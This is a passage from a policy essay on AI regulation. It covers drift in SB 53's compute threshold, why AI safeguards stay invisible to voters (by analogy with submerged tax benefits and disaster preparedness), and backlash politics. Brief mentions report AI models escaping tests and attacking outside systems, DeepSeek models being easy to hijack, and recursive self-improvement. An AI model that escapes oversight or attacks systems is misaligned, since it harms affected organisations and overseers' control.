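| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 1.7 years |

If *g* is 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds in a year, whereas the minimum wage took 16 years to lose a third of its value.

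The price of using AI has fallen much faster than any of these rates, but it does not measure the computation used in training. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology. A company can charge less because chips have become cheaper or because it accepts a smaller profit, without changing how many operations it used in training. Using 900 for *g* would therefore give the mistaken result that the training compute needed to match Grok 4 will fall to the American threshold in only twelve weeks.

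Some capable models already appear to fall below the compute threshold. In December 2026, forum user backslashN relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training, and that many had used considerably fewer (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, but that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

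Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the compute threshold, but it must publish a report only when it releases a model that is itself above the threshold. The law also encourages, but does not require, companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but if its statement is right, California could not have required them for much of what it released in 2026.

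Smaller models can also be riskier in some respects than larger ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When more models rise above it

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If training compute keeps growing, models well behind the frontier will eventually cross a threshold meant for the most advanced ones.

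In a made-up industry, two companies train models with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, four use 5 × 10²⁵ and eight use 5 × 10²⁴. Each company trains one new model a year, and each new model uses five times as much compute as the company's last. Even though no company joins the industry or catches up with another, two models exceed 10²⁶ operations in the first year, six in the second and fourteen in the third, for a total of 22.

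In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and a forecast by Epoch AI made similar calculations with real data, projecting how compute would be spread across future models. Epoch's central forecast assumed that the compute in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models by 18% a year. Epoch counted only notable, publicly known models, and treated versions built on the same base as one.

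| Date | Forecast | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Kumar and Manning | 24 |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 81 |
| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges in brackets come from Epoch's conservative and aggressive scenarios. The numbers are larger at the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed it by the end of 2028.

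The forecasts for 2026 may have been too high. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. More than a year later, the largest training run Epoch knew of was only slightly bigger. Anthropic's statement also suggests that leading developers have been getting more capability from each operation. But companies rarely publish their training compute, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

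Outside estimates of training compute are too imprecise to settle who is covered. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶, which includes California's threshold. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out.

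Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the growing coverage "scope creep". The revenue test limits the burden on smaller developers, because a California developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only a short report with each new frontier model. But the revenue figure is also fixed, so inflation and growing AI sales will bring more companies above it even if their models pose no greater risk.

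A single new compute threshold cannot correct both kinds of drift. The law would need a lower threshold to cover efficient, capable models again and a higher one to exempt models that have fallen behind.

### What training compute leaves out

A model can improve after training if its developer lets it use more computing power to answer each question. This "inference compute" doesn't count towards SB 53's threshold, and it has made models harder to compare. Epoch AI could not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, because those models do much of their reasoning while answering questions.

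Distillation creates a related gap. A developer trains a smaller model on answers from a larger one, so the smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities with much less compute. SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention compute used to produce training data. The EU Act's introductory text does include that compute, but a company that trains on answers from a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into that model.

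Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a new purpose, also raises the question of who is responsible. A small company could download a large open-weight model and remove its safeguards with little extra compute. SB 53 probably would not cover that company, because it defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

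A compute threshold for single models also misses the combined effect of many agents. Stewart reports Epoch's upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. A large group of agents could do serious damage even if the model they run on was trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

### A cheap first filter

These gaps would matter little if regulators used the threshold only to decide which models to examine first. A developer can check its training plans against the threshold in a few minutes, and a regulator needs no special tests to decide whether the law applies. Regulators can then use more careful measures to identify the dangerous models. The EU's system comes closest to this, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

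This defence is weaker for SB 53, whose threshold determines whether the law applies at all. A low-risk model above the threshold only creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the state has no second test to catch a dangerous model below it.

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes SB 53's narrow scope but worries that a fixed compute threshold will miss powerful new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. It doubts whether yearly advice to the legislature will be enough. SB 53's findings state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be needed.

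Other triggers could supplement or replace the compute number:

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Easy to check, and spares small companies | Misses a company that raises billions before it sells anything |
| Spending on AI research | Reflects a company's resources even if it trains efficiently | Companies can classify spending in different ways |
| Rank among current models | Rises automatically with the frontier | A developer cannot know its rank without its rivals' figures |
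| Tested capabilities | Closest to the risk itself | Regulators learn the answer only after training, and need good tests |
| Designation by a regulator | Can catch an unexpected danger | Depends on the regulator's skill and independence |

Epoch AI already uses a ranking in its own research, calling a model "frontier" if it is among the top five by training compute when it is released. This definition stays current, but it would do poorly against the standards California's department must apply, because a company could not tell before training whether its model would be in the top five, and outsiders could not check.

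A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has several triggers, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 AI staff. Its compute trigger starts at 10²⁶, but a commission could adjust it. A company would find it harder to avoid all these triggers than to train just below a single compute threshold, though a longer list gives lawyers more terms to dispute.

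### Who would ask for a new number

An outdated compute threshold most clearly benefits developers of efficient models just below it, including developers of open-weight models, some of them foreign. Large companies also benefit, because they have to file fewer reports on their smaller models. Like the employers who set up their own health plans after 1974, these companies can keep their advantage by blocking an update to the law.

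Leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a reason to want efficient rivals brought under the law, especially if those rivals take fewer precautions. A lower compute threshold could do this, but it would also cover more of the leading developers' own models, so they might prefer a test that applies to a whole company. Auditors gain clients as more developers cross the threshold, so they would have reason to resist raising it.

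Safety groups lose the most when capable models fall outside the law, since their purpose is to reduce the risk. Few members of the public are likely to join them. Galvin and Hacker point out that it is hard to mobilize voters against drift, because someone has to persuade them that an update would have prevented a particular harm. Growing companies that are about to cross the compute threshold object to being covered, but many would have to file only the short report, so they have little reason to fight over the number.

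The success of California's model makes its compute threshold harder to update. New York and Illinois use the same 10²⁶ threshold, and companies value having one definition across states. If California changed its number alone, developers would have to track two thresholds. A federal law could set a single definition, but Obernolte and Trahan's draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years, and states could do little in that time if the federal definition went out of date.

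California has begun to add new rules beside the old ones, which political scientists call layering. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That power would depend on what a company does, regardless of the size of its models. Newsom has also signed a bill to create a register of AI auditors and SB 813, the plan for state-approved verifiers, which had failed in 2025.

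Galvin and Hacker would expect workarounds like these additions. But drift may not have caused them, because the governor's office justifies them mainly by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. The additions could also leave the state with overlapping rules for different groups of developers.

In their guide to SB 53, Singer and colleagues say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, days before Newsom leaves office. The recommendations will give anyone who wants a new threshold a chance to ask for it, but the legislature doesn't have to respond.

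## Safeguards the public does not see

Few voters would notice if California's compute threshold, or most other AI safeguards, went out of date. For example, a test can expose a dangerous fault before anyone outside the company uses the model, and a developer can report an accident to officials who keep the report confidential. People seldom defend a measure they don't know exists, a problem political scientists have studied in tax breaks and disaster planning.

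### The submerged state

Many government benefits reach Americans through the tax code or a private company. Mettler, in *Invisibility and Policy Design*, calls these benefits the "submerged state". For example, a homeowner who claims a mortgage tax break can easily miss the government's part in it. Mettler estimates that such tax breaks for households cost well over what Social Security does in total.

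Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analysed a 2008 survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Americans, plus an extra 200 young adults and 200 people from low-income households. Interviewers first asked whether respondents had ever used a "government social program", and 57% said no. The interviewers then asked about 21 federal programmes one by one. About 95% of the people who had said no to the first question had used at least one, and 58% had used four or more.

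Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) lists Mettler's results for 19 of the programmes, giving the percentage of each programme's users who said they had never used a government social programme.

| Programme | Type | Share who said "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-free education savings accounts | Submerged | 64% |
| Home mortgage interest deduction | Submerged | 60% |
| Tax credits for college fees | Submerged | 60% |
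| Student loans | Submerged | 53% |
| Child and dependent care tax credit | Submerged | 52% |
| Earned income tax credit | Submerged | 47% |
| Social Security pensions and survivors' benefits | Direct | 44% |
| Pell Grants for college | Direct | 43% |
| Unemployment insurance | Direct | 43% |
| Veterans' benefits other than the GI Bill | Direct | 42% |
| GI Bill | Direct | 40% |
| Medicare | Direct | 40% |
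| Head Start | Direct | 37% |
| Social Security disability benefits | Direct | 29% |
| Supplemental Security Income | Direct | 28% |
| Medicaid | Direct | 28% |
| Cash welfare | Direct | 27% |
| Subsidised housing | Direct | 27% |
| Food Stamps | Direct | 25% |

Users were most likely to recognise programmes that made them deal with officials often. But when asked if they had ever used a government social programme, a quarter of Food Stamp users still said no, and the question's wording may be part of the reason. Among people who had used the same number of benefits, Mettler and Koch estimated a 54% chance that an extreme liberal would say yes and a 31% chance that an extreme conservative would. Some respondents may have known about their benefits but disliked the label "government social programme".

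In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Ellis and Faricy dispute the idea that people are unaware of these tax breaks. They find that citizens know about them and support them in line with their own economic interests. Both findings could be right, since a homeowner can know about the mortgage deduction without thinking of it as a social programme.

Mettler's *Revealing the Submerged State* describes an online experiment she ran with Matt Guardino on how information changes opinions. They asked people about several tax breaks, distracted them with questions about sport and entertainment, then explained the tax breaks and asked again. A plain description of the mortgage deduction made people slightly more favourable to it. When the explanation added that most of the money went to households making $100,000 or more, opposition among low-income respondents rose from 7% to 58%. Making a policy visible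 can therefore create opponents as well as supporters.

### When nothing happens

A homeowner who claims the mortgage deduction has a lower tax bill, and could learn that the government is responsible. But when flood defences keep a family's house dry, the family cannot see what would have happened without them, so it may not realise that it gained anything.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with their results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control.

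Preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million:

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

Each dollar therefore prevented more than $7 of damage in a single cycle and about $15 over the life of the investment. These are averages for past projects, and the next project might achieve less.

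Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out to about one extra vote for every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term.

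Timing may not be the only reason voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris, and most preparedness money also goes to shared needs. Healy and Malhotra's estimate for preparedness money paid directly to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would have rewarded it. Their results therefore fit a preference for direct payments about as well as a dislike of planning ahead.

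Later work supports the basic finding. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for the plans. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that when politicians' motives are hidden, fully rational voters, not only short-sighted ones, may keep re-electing incumbents who they know spend too little on prevention.

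The main challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a clear majority preferred prevention. Prevention stayed ahead after respondents had considered arguments for both sides. The paper also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

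But the researchers told survey respondents what prevention was and asked them to compare it with relief, whereas voters have to find out what the government has done. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain the earlier result, because relief follows a newsworthy event and prevention usually doesn't. Politicians may make the problem worse. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. If so, they have little reason to publicise their work on preparedness.

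### Why AI safeguards are harder to see

If a tester finds that a model can help with cyberattacks and the developer fixes the problem before release, users never use the version that could have harmed them. They may not hear about the tester either, particularly now that CAISI cannot publish its assessments.

Unpublished risk reports are even less visible. Suppose a California official reads a company's summary of the risks from its internal models and asks a question, and the company tightens its security as a result. The law has worked, but neither voters nor most legislators will know.

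A confidential incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, which the public could notice if someone told them about it. Publicity could therefore help people see what incident reporting does for them, but it cannot show them accidents that were prevented.

Disaster planners also have better evidence than AI regulators. Floods and storms happen often enough for Healy and Malhotra to estimate how much damage preparedness prevents. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for AI catastrophes, so an AI safety office cannot tell voters that each dollar it spends saves them fifteen. Meanwhile, companies feel the costs of the rules. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that rules against future dangers are easy to attack because they bring paperwork immediately but are unlikely to improve anyone's life soon.

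### What the state laws make public

The three state laws divide information between the public and officials in similar ways.

| Law | What companies publish | What goes to state officials | What the public should see later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of the risks from internal use | Yearly anonymised summaries of incidents and of whistleblower reports, from January 2027 |
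| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports | Annual reports from the state's oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; model reports | Incident reports | Audit reports, with the first audits due from 2028 |

SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but requires them to describe what they removed and explain why. It also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one by requesting it from the state.

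By early December 2026, the public could read companies' safety frameworks and model reports but had no official count of incidents, because California's first summary was not yet due. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Published documents had already helped outsiders check on companies. For example, the Midas Project relied on OpenAI's own framework in its complaint against the company.

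The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI, which had no duty under SB 53 to disclose it. People who followed the story learned that AI could be dangerous, but not that a state law was protecting them.

SB 53 can achieve much of its purpose without public attention. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and they want California to ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. A few well-informed officials could use that evidence to write better rules. But those officials may be the only people who know what the state would lose if legislators ended the reporting duties.

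### Popular rules that few people vote on

Most people like the idea of AI rules. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, published an experiment with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about various harms from AI, and more than a quarter signed a real petition for regulation.

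Neither result shows that people know about existing safeguards. SB 53 had not taken effect when Gallup asked its question, and Britain has no equivalent law. Someone can want the government to test AI models without having heard of CAISI, and that person would not notice if it closed.

Public support for AI safety rules also does not show that people would base their votes on the issue. When Leicht wrote in 2025, it was missing from the priorities people gave pollsters. The British experiment suggests that other effects of AI are more likely to make people act. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having data centres near their communities. A safety framework protects no specific group like the neighbours of a data centre, who worry about their water and electricity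 bills.

The success of pro-safety candidates in the November 2026 midterms may be a sign of change, if those votes were about safety and not data centres. SB 53 would have a constituency among voters only if people knew about the law, connected it with something they value and were ready to punish a legislator who weakened it. The polls show only that many people would approve of such a law if someone described it to them.

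### Ways to make prevention visible

California could publish individual incident reports after a delay, with sensitive details removed. Journalists and researchers could then follow the same problem across several companies, which an anonymised yearly total would not allow. But the number of reports would be a poor measure of success, since it might rise because models became more dangerous or because companies got better at noticing and reporting problems.

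Lawmakers could also give the law identifiable beneficiaries. They could require developers to warn any organisation that their models had attacked, or whose software their models had found a way to break into. Hospitals, banks and software companies would then receive useful warnings that they would lose if the law were repealed. This is probably the most promising option, because it would turn a general protection into a service for organisations that already know how to lobby. It also fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters rewarded help that went directly to individuals.

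Testers could also publicise the releases they stopped or changed. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Americans could see from those countries what Kelsey had prevented. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress strengthened the drug laws.

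AI testers will rarely have such a clear comparison, because developers tend to release the same model in many countries at once. The testers can still explain what they found and what might have happened. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the project is bipartisan and not wasteful, and if officials explain which losses it will avoid. An AI agency that publicised its successes would also have to avoid choosing dramatic cases over important ones.

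Whistleblowers can reveal what companies and officials keep private, and the California and Illinois laws protect them. But they mainly expose failures, because an employee is much more likely to speak out about a test the company skipped than about one that worked. A scandal could show people why they need the law, or it could convince them that the law is useless.

### The case for quiet

Companies may tell officials less if they expect the public to read their reports. A developer whose incident report will appear in the news has good reason to let its lawyers write it and to describe the incident as narrowly as the law allows. A detailed public report could also help attackers exploit a weakness that other developers have not yet fixed.

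Aviation has found a compromise between confidentiality and disclosure. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and adds many of the reports to a public database. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, which gives them a reason to be candid.

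NASA's incident reporting system for pilots would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which company a report described. SB 53 also makes reporting compulsory, while NASA's system is voluntary. California can fine a company for failing to report an incident, but it would struggle to prove that a vague report had left out something important.

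Visibility can also attract partisan attacks. Leicht argued in 2024 that binding rules had provoked organised opposition, while the AI safety institutes had built expertise with far less resistance. On this account, the opponents of SB 1047 had come to know one another during the fight and would be ready for the next bill. In 2025 Leicht added that quiet deals between the parties work only for measures that impose small burdens, because one side will be tempted to turn a more burdensome measure into a public fight. SB 53 mainly requires companies to produce documents, so it is better suited to avoiding such a fight than SB 1047 was.

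CAISI's experience since then supports only part of this argument. It outlasted Biden's executive order but lost its director and its freedom to publish. Senator Budd's letter defending it relied on reports CAISI had already released, and he would have had much less to defend if it had worked entirely in private.

Budd's letter also suggests that a safeguard may not need a mass audience. Insurers, hospital security teams and legislators' staff could all use incident data in their work. They would notice if it stopped arriving and would know whom to call. California could give them detailed reports under confidentiality rules and give the public a summary. But opponents could then portray the law as an arrangement among insiders, and most voters would know too little about it to disagree.

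## Opposition that a policy creates

A policy can have organised opponents before it has any defenders. Voters may never notice an AI safety rule, for example, but the companies it covers know what it costs them. Congress repealed a popular expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older and disabled people, within seventeen months. In 2025 it cut much of a climate law whose designers had tried to give both parties a reason to keep it. Opponents of state AI safety laws organised even sooner, before the laws took effect.

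### How policies make enemies

In self-undermining feedback, a policy's own effects build opposition to it. In a 2015 article, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this can happen. The policy may impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organised. Politicians may draw voters' attention to its costs, since people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Or new alternatives to the policy may appear, giving critics something to propose instead.

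Farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups backed the EU's biofuels policy at first, according to a 2017 study by Grace Skogstad. As people learned how the policy affected land use and food prices, some of these supporters became opponents, and the EU reduced its help for biofuels without ending it.

Countermobilisation is organised resistance to a policy or to the threat of one. It can begin before a law has had any effects, so it does not always involve self-undermining feedback. Patashnik argues in *Countermobilization* (2023) that sustained resistance requires motives, means and opportunities, according to a review by SoRelle (2025). People must believe they have something significant to lose, have the money or organisation to fight, and find officials who will listen. The United States offers many opportunities, because a group that loses in Congress can try the courts, the president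 or the states.

People can oppose a policy because they feel it threatens their status, even if it takes no money or benefits from them. This was true of people in North Carolina who fought legal protections for transgender residents.

Resistance is most likely when a policy's losses are visible and fall on organised groups, and when its benefits arrive late. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, argues that policies that benefit scattered or poorly organised groups, such as consumers, are especially exposed to backlash.

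Patashnik also collected *New York Times* articles about backlash from 1960 to 2019 and found that episodes had become more common since the 1970s, which he attributes partly to polarisation between the parties. Journalists may also have started using the word more freely, so the count is a rough guide. SoRelle objects that his definition includes ordinary interest-group politics, and suggests keeping the term for people who fear a loss of status. That would make the concept more precise, but it would exclude companies protecting their profits, which can threaten a law as much as offended voters can.

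Public opinion can also turn against a policy without anyone organising. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat: people ask for less when government does more than they want, and for more when it does too little. Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi, in *Beyond Positive and Negative*, contrast this model with Pierson's view that established policies build their own support. They point out that the thermostat model describes fairly quick reactions to a change in policy, while Pierson was interested in institutions that develop over decades.

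After Donald Trump first became president, American support for free trade and public spending rose as the government moved the other way, which seems to fit the thermostat model. Supporters of the Affordable Care Act also came to outnumber its opponents for the first time since 2010. That might mean the Act had built a constituency, but the thermostat model would predict the same rise under a president who was trying to repeal it.

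If the model applies to AI, some of the demand for rules could fade once governments adopt them. But people would first have to notice the rules, and few seem to have noticed the state laws.

### The Medicare expansion that lasted sixteen months

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act began with wide support from both parties. President Reagan had called for better protection against ruinous medical bills, and Congress passed the Act in June 1988 by 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. The Act capped what patients paid for hospital and doctors' bills and added coverage for prescription drugs.

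Congress made Medicare's members pay for all of this through two charges, which Morreale (1991) describes in *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*. Everyone enrolled in the optional cover for doctors' bills would pay an extra $4 a month, rising to $10.20 by 1993. People who owed at least $150 in federal income tax would also pay a supplement of 15% of their tax ($22.50 for every $150), up to $800 a year per person. A pensioner would therefore reach the maximum with a tax bill of about $5,300.

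Moon (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, calculated that the 70% of members with the lowest incomes would have spent less on health care overall. Only about one in twenty members would have paid the full supplement. But many of those who owed it already had similar cover from a former employer or a private insurer, so Congress was charging them for something they did not need.

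The timing added to the opposition, because the charges began in 1989 but the drug benefit was to arrive in stages between 1991 and 1993. In any year, few people had bills large enough to reach the new caps. Many people had also expected the Act to pay for long nursing home stays, the expense they feared most, but it did not.

The opponents also had the means to fight the Act. Better-off pensioners were used to writing to Congress, and the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, a lobby group, attacked the Act by direct mail. California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was ‘Catastrophic’* describes a crowd jeering Dan Rostenkowski, who had steered tax reform through the House three years earlier, after a meeting with constituents. One protester climbed onto the bonnet of his car, and he had to get out and face the crowd again before he could drive away.

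According to Econlib (2010), an economics blog, the House then voted 360 to 66 for repeal, with nearly the same members who had passed the Act. Representative Pete Stark complained that the House was giving in to "a small group of the wealthiest seniors" at the expense of the majority (Los Angeles Times, *The House*). Congress completed the repeal in November 1989, sixteen months after Reagan signed the Act.

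Andrea Campbell found that older Americans' political strength came partly from Social Security. One policy had thus helped to create the constituency that destroyed another policy meant for the same people.

Congress kept the Act's improvements to Medicaid, including cover for poor pregnant women and infants and protection for the savings of people whose spouse was in a nursing home. General taxation paid for these, so no group of pensioners received a bill.

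Patashnik's 2019 article recommends making a programme more redistributive only once it is established. The 1988 Act instead required richer members to subsidise poorer ones from the first year. The designers of the Affordable Care Act learned from this and had some popular benefits start almost immediately.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its missing defenders

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the most important recent attempt to design a law to create its own supporters. Its main climate measures were tax credits for clean energy. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) values them at up to $730 billion over ten years. Democrats passed the law without any Republican votes. They chose subsidies over taxes on pollution partly to avoid creating losers, and hoped that new factories would give workers, companies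 and their representatives a reason to defend the credits.

Most of the early investment went to districts that Republicans represented, as this strategy required. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans, led by Andrew Garbarino of New York, asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the credits outright. Mihan and Fankhauser predicted in January 2025 that as many as 32 House Republicans might oppose a full repeal, many more than were needed to stop one.

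In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that cut the credits deeply. Nordhaus reports in *After the Green Vortex* that fourteen of the letter's signatories were still in Congress and that none of them voted against the bill. It passed by a single vote, so any one of them could have stopped it. Nordhaus, a longstanding critic of the Democrats' climate strategy, thinks the signatories cared more about party loyalty, Medicaid and the deduction for state and local taxes than about the credits.

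Four Republican senators, including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, had asked their leaders to protect the credits, and the Senate gave wind and solar developers more time to start construction than the House had. Trump signed the result, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on 4 July 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* describes the act's main changes.

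| Technology | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended credits of $7,500 for new cars and $4,000 for used ones |
| Solar and wind power | Phased out the credits over about two years |
| Clean hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction forward five years, to the end of 2027 |
| Battery manufacturing | Set the credit to end by 2033 |
| Critical minerals | Began a phase-out in 2031 for a credit that had no end date |
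| Nuclear power | Kept the main credits for plants that start construction by 2033, with new limits on foreign ties |
| Advanced geothermal power | Left the credits largely intact |
| Carbon capture | Kept the credit, and raised the rate for carbon used to extract oil to match the rate for storing it |

This pattern does not match the location of the factories. The law cut support most for electric cars, wind and solar, which Trump disliked, although they had attracted much of the investment. It kept more support for technologies that Republicans already favoured, some of which were also cheap to subsidise because companies had built so little.

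### Why the factories did not create a constituency

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared the 2024 presidential vote in counties that received clean-energy factories with the vote in similar counties that did not. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, which summarises their work, reports no sign that the factories helped the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris.

To find out why, they interviewed people near two Ford battery plants. Ford expected the plant in Calhoun County, Michigan, to employ 1,700 people and the one in Hardin County, Kentucky, to employ 5,000, or one for every 22 Hardin County residents. Nearly everyone interviewed recognised the value of the jobs. But most credited state governments, which had bought land and offered incentives, and thought the plants would go ahead without federal help. Some reasoned that Ford had already spent too much to pull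 back.

The companies' sunk investment had made local people too confident that the factories were safe, so they had less reason to defend the policy behind the plants. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would turn both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

Opponents were easier to organise than supporters because they already lived beside the Michigan plant. Most of the future factory workers had not yet been hired, and many would have to come from elsewhere. In the August 2024 primary for the Marshall Township board, three challengers who campaigned against the plant defeated the incumbents by wide margins. Leaders of the construction unions understood what the federal credits were worth, but their members were thinly spread in a farming area, and one leader struggled to convince his members that Trump would remove the credits.

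A national study, *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026), similarly found that people living closer to a clean-energy project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit President Biden. *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* (DeSmith) reports that in the researchers' three surveys of more than 5,000 people, about 49% held their governor at least partly responsible for clean-energy projects, and 41% said the same of Biden. The researchers also collected public statements about more than 300 projects. Companies and governors spoke most often, and both gave more credit to state and local officials than to the federal government.

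Biden had reason to keep a low profile in Republican areas. On Heatmap's podcast, Gazmararian discussed the trade-off between taking credit for a policy and making it last. If Biden had put his name on every factory, a Republican representative would have found the credits harder to defend. But because he often left his name off, voters had little reason to connect the factories with the law.

Republicans repealed the clean-energy credits but left the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 law to support chip manufacturing largely intact. Nordhaus attributes this to the Republican votes those two laws had received. If he is right, votes from both parties protect a law better than local spending does. But Republicans also wanted savings to pay for tax cuts, and the credits were an obvious source.

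Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* is more positive about the design. The law provoked nothing like the Tea Party, the conservative movement that fought the Affordable Care Act, and few people blame it for Harris's defeat. By this account, the subsidies avoided a backlash, and the mistake was adding strict regulations as well. The two views are compatible, because a policy can avoid public opposition and still have too few supporters when its opponents take power.

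The law also had less than three years to build support. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing it earlier would have changed much, because both states had courted carmakers for decades and Ford had announced the Kentucky plant before the law passed. But two plants cannot represent the whole country, and workers at a factory that has been open for ten years might behave differently.

### Resistance to state AI laws, 2025–2026

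The House's 2025 budget bill also contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state regulation of AI. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The same bill threatened both the clean-energy credits and the states' power to regulate AI, but only the states' power had defenders who would break with their party.

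Opponents of state rules next turned to elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports a single national framework and had more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Other legislators could see that they might face heavy campaign spending if they backed such a law, but Illinois legislators passed SB 315 about six months later. Groups that favoured safety rules also spent heavily.

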